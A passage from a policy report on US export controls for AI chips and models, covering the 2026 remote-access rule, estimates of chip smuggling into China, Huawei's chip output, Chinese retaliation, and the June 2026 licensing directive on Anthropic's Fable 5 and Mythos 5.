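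The US made this bargain more explicit in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, which applied the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the new rule offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopt matching controls. An allied government can thus keep control of licensing decisions by writing rules that the US finds acceptable. If it declines, BIS may regulate its companies directly.

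The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would set a deadline for allied governments to bring their controls on chip-making equipment into line with the American ones. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' products. The threat is credible because ASML's machines contain American parts. But it could also lead ASML and its Japanese competitors to redesign their machines without those parts, and make allied governments resent a policy they might have joined willingly.

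### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to set licensing terms for AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, and countries under arms embargoes would have had none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had a national cap on total TPP. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the treatment of this middle group to wartime rationing. A company in one of these countries could have received more than six times the national cap if the Bureau had certified its security and compliance.

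The caps did not apply to small orders. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time.

Chip companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025, just before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Meanwhile, companies in Southeast Asia were building data centres with American chips and renting them to Chinese customers. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Non-Chinese companies bought the chips, which never entered China.

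### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and adds a control on data centres anywhere outside the United States. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to such a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips concerned.

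Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 of these chips are enough to exceed the threshold. They would fill about 95 servers of eight chips each. The National Law Review's article made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
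| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were B200s, they totaled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. On the same assumption, Tencent's 15,000 chips would total 45 times the threshold. Tan considers 2,300 chips orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. He had suggested that BIS examine only clusters large enough to do that, but BIS chose a far lower threshold. The threshold also becomes stricter with each generation of hardware, because fewer chips are needed to reach it.

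The threshold counts computing power supplied to the restricted companies, so a data centre with 100,000 chips can stay below it if its Chinese customers use only a few hundred. It is less clear whether an operator must add these customers' use together. Katten describes the threshold in terms of one company's access and advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group, but Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" in the plural.

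BIS adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot get under the threshold by spreading that customer's work over several sites. Data centers are linked if they share resources and workloads as a single whole, and a digital connection between them is enough.

#### Knowing the customer's customer

The control depends on what the chip seller knows, and under US export rules "knowledge" includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly probable. To show that it did not know of such a use, the seller must get information from the data centre about how it checks its customers. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This shifts much of the investigation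 from the government to Nvidia and the companies that build servers, which can at least refuse to supply an evasive customer.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the duty also covers a data centre customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A chip seller could find this very hard to check, since it would need to know about contracts two or three steps away from its own.

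The control also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre later starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the chips' operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in importing them. Data centres that were already doing so in November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS will judge applications case by case, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what it will consider, or what happens to an operator whose application is still pending at the deadline.

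The only exemption based on use covers computing power used solely for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for shoppers and social media users. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. The exemption is uncertain, because Katten found a passage in BIS's explanation suggesting that operators serving recommender systems may continue for only 90 days before they too need a licence.

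#### Five more countries, and foreign factories

Any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the user is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries too high. About 45 countries now face such a requirement, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

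Buyers in the five countries are exempt if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier reports its shipments every month. This favours the big American cloud companies over local competitors, which must apply for each licence. Tan says these American companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, where WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for facilities that American companies run.

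The United Arab Emirates has better terms than any of the five. Most shipments of advanced chips to the country need a licence, but officials approve applications by default, and the government and certain companies need none. BIS granted these terms in July 2026, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest in American data centres. Access to chips evidently depends on political relations as well as the risk of diversion.

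The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory produce it. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from such a factory is a restricted data-centre chip. Factories could previously rebut this presumption in some cases by confirming that the chip had few enough transistors. The rule largely withdraws that option for designers in the countries that need licences, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Although the rule is aimed at China, it can also affect a friendly country. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that lack approval.

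### Does US law allow it?

BIS calls the data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is true as policy, because a ban on selling a chip achieves little if the same customer can rent it. But the Export Control Reform Act regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and a company in Malaysia that rents out computing power sends its customer only the results, not the chip.

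BIS used to agree with that objection. In January 2009 it advised a company that providing computational capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It confirmed the position in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access. That support suggests BIS was not sure it already had this power.

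BIS's best reply is that the new rule regulates the chip rather than the computing service. Governments have long refused to license exports because of what the buyer would do with the item. Requiring a licence to export thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas, is not generally seen as regulating the manufacture of the gas. This argument seems strong for chips that have not yet been shipped. Tan also thinks BIS could always have attached remote-access conditions to its chip licences, although it had not done so.

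The argument is weaker for a chip that a foreign company already owns and keeps in the same building. Here BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of use. This reading fits the rule's wording, but when the only change is that a new customer logs in, the licence requirement comes close to regulating the service itself. WilmerHale also points out that BIS has ordered existing data centres to obtain licences without identifying which prohibition those licences would lift.

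BIS's position is weakest on past rentals. It now maintains that renting has been restricted since 2023 whenever a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It reasons that the older rule covered exports "for an entity" based there, and that "for" includes "on behalf of". It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable, and the earlier record supports that view. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS described supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. That is a milder description than one would expect if BIS already considered such supply to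 need a licence.

A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency rules. The question might first reach a court when a company contests a penalty. Many companies will probably comply before then, because a company whose data centres depend on American chips can hardly risk losing its supply.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because of the same legal limits. Chips installed in Virginia have never been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent them unless another restriction applies. Tan warns that blocking only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips in the United States instead. He suspects they have preferred Southeast Asia so far because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the United States.

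## What the chip controls have achieved: smuggling, substitution and retaliation

American export controls have not kept advanced AI chips out of China. Smugglers have probably supplied about a third of the country's AI computing power. Even so, China has only around a tenth of the world's total, and its own factories cannot yet make enough chips to close the gap. Whether that counts as success depends partly on how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, which nobody can observe.

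### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, putting the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

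Epoch estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch subtracted some for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The second used sales within China, where reselling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

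Epoch's estimate is weakest on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its central guess is about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also make up about 90% of the reported total. Courts have not yet ruled on the allegations in either case.

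Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk projected its figure from the CNAS one, and Epoch took much of its resale method from CNAS, so the three are closer to one estimate revised twice than to three independent ones. CNAS relied partly on 132 listings in Chinese online marketplaces and called their stock figures patchy and probably unreliable.

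Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

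C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips it could find named in documents. The number is tiny, but most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. If the aim is to hinder weapons design, 56 chips in laboratories that do this work could matter more than thousands in an online retailer's data centre.

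None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home (cited in Fortune, 2025). Chinese developers therefore have more computing power than the chips inside China provide.

### The prosecutions

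In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Hindustan Times article *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

The largest case is the Supermicro indictment of March 2026. Prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. In the indictment, they identify only $510 million worth as having reached China, in April and May 2025, but they appear to believe that most of the rest did too.

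After the real servers had left, the defendants allegedly filled the space with dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed two people using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the fakes, according to Fortune (2026). The dummies passed one inspection and later a Commerce Department audit. Fortune reported in April that two of the defendants had pleaded not guilty and a third was at large. Supermicro's chief executive says the company was a victim. Prosecutors also suspect an Nvidia employee of involvement, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* notes that they are not investigating Nvidia as a company.

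Smaller cases follow a similar route. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. They accuse him of using false end-user paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need authorisation over a mobile network, notes that investigators in such cases worked backwards from shipping and payment records, months or years later. A licence controls the sale, but after that the authorities depend on documents and occasional visits.

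### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch bases its figure for Megaspeed on the missing 50,000, and its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the next month. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. But the department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List for another 17 months, until a scandal made the case front-page news.

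In autumn 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of spying for China, and that she had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China calls the spying claim groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November (Reuters, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, 2026), and eleven days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him (Nolan, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). The board said input from senior US officials had satisfied it that he posed no national security risk, but neither his resignation nor his reinstatement is evidence about where the chips went.

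On the day of the reinstatement, the Commerce Department announced it was adding Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips illegally. Singapore suspects that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

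The delay may be the most worrying part of the case for anyone hoping to use export controls on AI. The authorities had the buyer's name, the seller's records and access to the site by mid-2025, but by the end of November 2026 they still had not publicly established where the chips were.

### A comparison with Russia's weapons

Western microchips have also reached Russia despite export bans. Investigators repeatedly found American and European chips in missiles and drones that Russia used against Ukraine after 2022. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that smugglers still supply both countries. According to Scowcroft, EU controls have helped to cut exports to Russia by 54% since 2021, but a cut of that size may not stop missile production, because a missile uses a modest number of cheap chips, many of them mass-produced for civilian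 products.

A cluster for training advanced AI needs thousands of chips of a few expensive types, along with a lot of electricity and technical support. Smuggling that supplies enough chips to keep a missile factory running could therefore leave an AI developer far short of what it needs. But smuggling AI chips is much more profitable, so the same obstacles will deter fewer people.

### What Chinese factories can make

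Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million much more powerful chips. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Still, on these estimates Huawei will add more computing power in 2026 than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

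Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on paper, but it costs about $40,000. If the best version of the Ascend 950 costs around $20,000, as Epoch assumes, the B300 is about 3.4 times as fast per dollar. The two are roughly equal in memory speed per dollar, which matters for running trained models. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting 384 of them in one system, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. In practice, Huawei loses some of these gains because software for Chinese chips is less reliable and less well documented than Nvidia's.

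Huawei's difficulties begin with manufacturing equipment. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and has to use older deep ultraviolet ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch does not expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

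At the moment the shortage of memory is worse. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another next to the processor, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch breaks down Huawei's expected output for 2026 by the memory it uses:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, not the high-bandwidth kind | 750,000 |
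| High-bandwidth memory stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei is not supposed to have or cannot easily replace. Epoch thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also contribute to the shortage of Chinese memory. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that China's main memory maker, CXMT, faces somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC but also cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

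Huawei has clearly taken over much of Nvidia's business in China. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects Nvidia's share to be 8% in 2026, with Huawei's near 50%. But market share is a poor measure of whether China has replaced what it lost, because half of a market that cannot get enough chips may be a small amount of computing power.

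### Why Chinese models are close behind

Since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis of customs records. The gap is even wider between the two countries' largest data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

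The gap between the models is much smaller. The best Chinese models are months rather than years behind the best American ones, and China leads in open-weight models. There are several reasons to doubt that this means the controls failed.

One is timing, because a model depends on chips its developer acquired a year or more earlier. Chinese companies had several ways to get good chips. They bought the A800 and H800 legally until October 2023, and then almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the April 2025 restriction. They also obtained smuggled chips and rented others. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Controls on manufacturing equipment take even longer to affect models, because they affect factories first, then the chips those factories make,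 and then the developers who use those chips.

A country can train one excellent model with a small part of its computing power, so a chip shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers its companies can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That gap is consistent with a chip shortage, though lower prices and weaker demand may explain much of it. Companies that are behind can also learn from methods that leading developers have published or already shown to work, which takes fewer resources than discovering them.

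China's lead in open-weight models is also compatible with a chip shortage, because a developer that releases its weights does not have to supply the chips on which other people run the model. Releasing weights therefore suits a company short of chips, but it also wins users and influence abroad, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the controls caused the strategy.

The narrow gap between American and Chinese models therefore doesn't show whether the controls worked. They may have had no effect, or they may have kept Chinese developers from catching up or pulling ahead. How much the gap matters depends on the aim of the controls. A large advantage in computing power may help the United States economically and militarily even if the best models are similar. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of other hands, a delay of a few months achieves little unless somebody uses those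 months to prepare.

### China's retaliation

China has retaliated with export controls on minerals. It has a near-monopoly on several critical materials, including rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, aircraft parts and chip production. In December 2024, the same month the United States widened its controls on chip-making equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven categories of rare earths. That move was a response to President Trump's tariffs, so the chip controls did not cause all of the retaliation.

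In October 2025 China added five more categories and began applying its controls on critical materials to foreign companies. Its export control law already claimed authority over foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods or products containing controlled Chinese items. SIPRI notes that only the United States had previously made such a claim, and that China had strongly criticised it for doing so. A manufacturer in one foreign country could now need China's permission to sell its own product to a customer in another, much as the foreign direct product rule can require US permission.

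Trump and Xi Jinping soon agreed a truce, and China suspended the October measures for a year. The licensing requirements of April 2025 remained. After the two leaders met again in May 2026, US officials said that Beijing was granting rare-earth licences as agreed, but American buyers told Scowcroft that China was processing them slowly. European importers complained that Chinese officials asked how they would use the materials, and sometimes requested photographs of their production lines. China learns from the answers which foreign companies depend on it, and could use that information in a later dispute.

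The suspension was due to expire in November 2026. Washington extended its own part of the truce, the pause on the Entity List's ownership rule. The extension suggests that the truce survived the deadline, but it is only indirect evidence about China's October measures. Despite the truce, Washington introduced the rule on remote access and the Megaspeed listing within two weeks after the deadline.

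Retaliation has nevertheless restrained Washington. Before it listed Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. It held back from listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration did not want to escalate tensions with Beijing. HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* repeats these findings from Reuters. Leaving CXMT off the list is especially awkward because its memory could ease Huawei's worst shortage.

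### Did the controls buy time or speed up self-reliance?

The case that the controls bought time rests mainly on manufacturing equipment. China still lacks extreme ultraviolet machines despite its money and political will, and without them SMIC's process remains well behind TSMC's. Huawei was also less independent than it appeared. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Korean companies. McGuire concludes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Smuggling also supports this case, because buyers would be unlikely to pay up to twice the normal price for illegal Nvidia chips if Chinese ones were as good. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that Reuters had examined more than 150 Chinese documents and found projects worth over $3 billion that rely on restricted Nvidia chips,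 although that sum includes buildings and power supply.

The opposite argument is that the controls gave Huawei customers. Before them, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a weaker chip with worse software, so Huawei had little income or feedback with which to improve it. That changed when Washington cut off the better product. Huang argued in 2025 that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, as SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reports. He had an obvious commercial interest, but the mechanism is plausible. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency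 across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Such suppliers, once established, would remain even if Washington lifted the controls.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different controls. Restrictions on finished chips gave Huawei customers, while restrictions on equipment and memory limited how many chips it could make for them. The weakest policy would be to deny China chips but let it buy the equipment to make them, since this would create demand for a domestic industry and let China build one. The October 2022 controls carried roughly this risk until the Netherlands and Japan agreed to similar controls on their own equipment.

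China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, treated chips as a priority. The controls therefore cannot have caused all of the growth in Huawei's revenue, and a fair test would compare that growth with what China's existing plans would have produced without the controls.

Output of chips made entirely from Chinese parts would be better evidence than total output or revenue. Epoch predicts that such chips will provide about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei reached 10% with Chinese-made memory and processors, the equipment controls would be far weaker than their defenders think. It would also help to compare progress on restricted chips with progress on older types, for which China could still buy the machines. If restrictions drive self-reliance, progress relative to earlier trends should be fastest where they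 are tightest.

The most direct test of whether the controls have helped to create a lasting competitor would be to let Chinese companies choose freely between Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's. The H200 licences might have provided that test, but Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry. In November 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). For now, the evidence that controls have slowed China is considerably stronger for equipment than for chips.

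## Controls on AI models and on access to them

Chip controls limit how many advanced models a country can train and run, but they do not stop people there from using a model trained elsewhere. To prevent that, a government has to control either the model's weights or access to the running model, and export law was not written for either. The United States issued one rule on weights, in January 2025, and never enforced it. In June 2026 it tried to control access through a private letter that led Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide for 18 days.

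### How export law classifies a model

Control lists have no general category for AI models, so an exporter has to work out whether a model counts as software or technology. SIPRI's 2026 analysis of AI algorithms, training data and models explains the tests for both.

Software needs a licence if a list entry describes it by technical parameters, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of another listed item. A guidance program written for a listed missile would meet the second test. Governments differ in how strictly they interpret that test, so the same program may need a licence in one country but not in another.

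Technology means the specific information that people need to develop, produce or use a product. The Wassenaar Arrangement's definition gives examples of the forms it can take, including blueprints, formulae and "models". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the same word in the American regulations back to at least 1996, so the drafters almost certainly did not mean large neural networks. Such information needs a licence only if it is "required", rather than merely helpful, for a listed item to reach or exceed the controlled level of performance.

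Each test determines which software or information belongs to a listed product. A general-purpose model does not belong to any particular product, and neither do the learning algorithms behind it. SIPRI thinks those algorithms would mostly fall outside the "required" test even if the finished model needed a licence.

The usual end-use controls, on weapons of mass destruction and on military users in embargoed countries, still apply to unlisted models.

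### The same model before and after retraining

Suppose a company wants to sell a foreign customer a copy of the weights of a general-purpose model it has trained, which can read text and images. No entry on the control list describes the model. The company did not design it for a listed product, since it can summarise contracts as well as recognise tanks. A weapons engineer might find the model useful, but it is not "required" because the weapon could reach its listed performance without it. The company can therefore export the weights without a licence unless it knows of a prohibited end use.

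Suppose the company first retrains the model on labelled aerial images of military vehicles so that an armed drone can select targets. If the drone's targeting system is on the munitions list, the company has modified software for use in a listed item and probably needs a licence. The weights may also be "required" technology if the system cannot reach its listed performance without them.

A licensing officer could not tell the two versions apart by looking at the files, because both can have the same number of weights and differ only in their values. The officer would have to examine how the company trained them. SIPRI suggests looking at the training data, because each round of selection and labelling shows more of the developer's purpose. Many arms producers build or commission their own data sets, which makes the data easier to examine.

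The tests are much weaker if the customer does the retraining. The company exports a general-purpose model, which needs no licence, and the customer then retrains it as a targeting system. Only an end-use control could apply, and only if the company knew of the plan and the customer was in a country that the control covers. This is probably the largest gap in the tests, because retraining a model costs far less than training one from scratch. SIPRI accepts that governments could not license every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

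Enforcement is difficult even when a model clearly needs a licence. Weights usually leave a country as an upload or a download, which does not pass through customs, so authorities have to find violations afterwards through audits and digital forensics. They also depend on exporters knowing the rules, and according to SIPRI some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

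Most of these controls stop applying once a model's weights are published, because the exemption for publicly available software covers open weights. In the United States, the exemption is section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links it to the constitutional protection of free access to information. The exemption also makes practical sense, because a licence requirement cannot keep a model from one buyer when everyone else can download it.

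A developer can therefore take a dual-use model out of export control by publishing it. A company that wants to send unpublished weights to a single foreign partner may face more legal difficulty than one that posts the same file on a public website. End-use controls are little help, because the American exemption puts published software outside the regulations. Even without the exemption, the developer would not know who was downloading the file or why.

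To close this gap, a government would have to restrict publication at home as well as abroad. That would no longer be an export control in the ordinary sense, and in the United States it would face the free-speech objections that encryption controls faced in the 1990s. It also wouldn't stop Chinese developers, who publish the best open-weight models.

### The one rule written for weights

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the American control list. The entry covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose weights are not published, if they were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The Bureau also added a foreign direct product rule for this entry, so that the control could also reach weights produced abroad.

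ECCN 4E091 avoided the classification problem by listing the weights directly, so exporters did not have to work out which weapon they belonged to. They only had to check whether the computing power used in training exceeded a threshold, although the threshold would have become outdated, as the encryption limits did. The entry covered only the weights, so a foreign customer would not have needed a licence to send questions to a model whose weights stayed on an American server.

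The control on weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS says "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Holland & Knight reports that BIS removed the entry for weights and its foreign direct product rule in November 2026. BIS did not replace the entry.

ECCN 4E091 was therefore still formally on the list in June 2026, when the Commerce Department decided to restrict two AI models. The department did not use it. Doing so would have revived a rule that the administration had promised to abolish, and the rule would not have applied to ordinary users.

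### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. It invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The government had seen the model before its release and had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of them.

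At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. American export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

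Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Americans lost access too, although the letter did not restrict them. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, including the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained offline. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could vet its users by name.

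The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had strengthened the safeguards, working closely with the government. It also made four commitments:

- to give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- to notify the government quickly of significant misuse or failures of safeguards, and to share its threat reports before publishing them;
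- to set up teams, and set aside computing power, for joint research and government testing;
- to work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic describes these partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation. Neither side has said publicly whether Lutnick demanded them as a condition of lifting the controls, although he wrote on X that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so in order to comply with the directive.

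In the same month, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with the government beforehand. The review process in the executive order was still formally voluntary, but other developers could see what had happened, and a company that declined now had reason to fear receiving a similar letter.

### The two legal grounds

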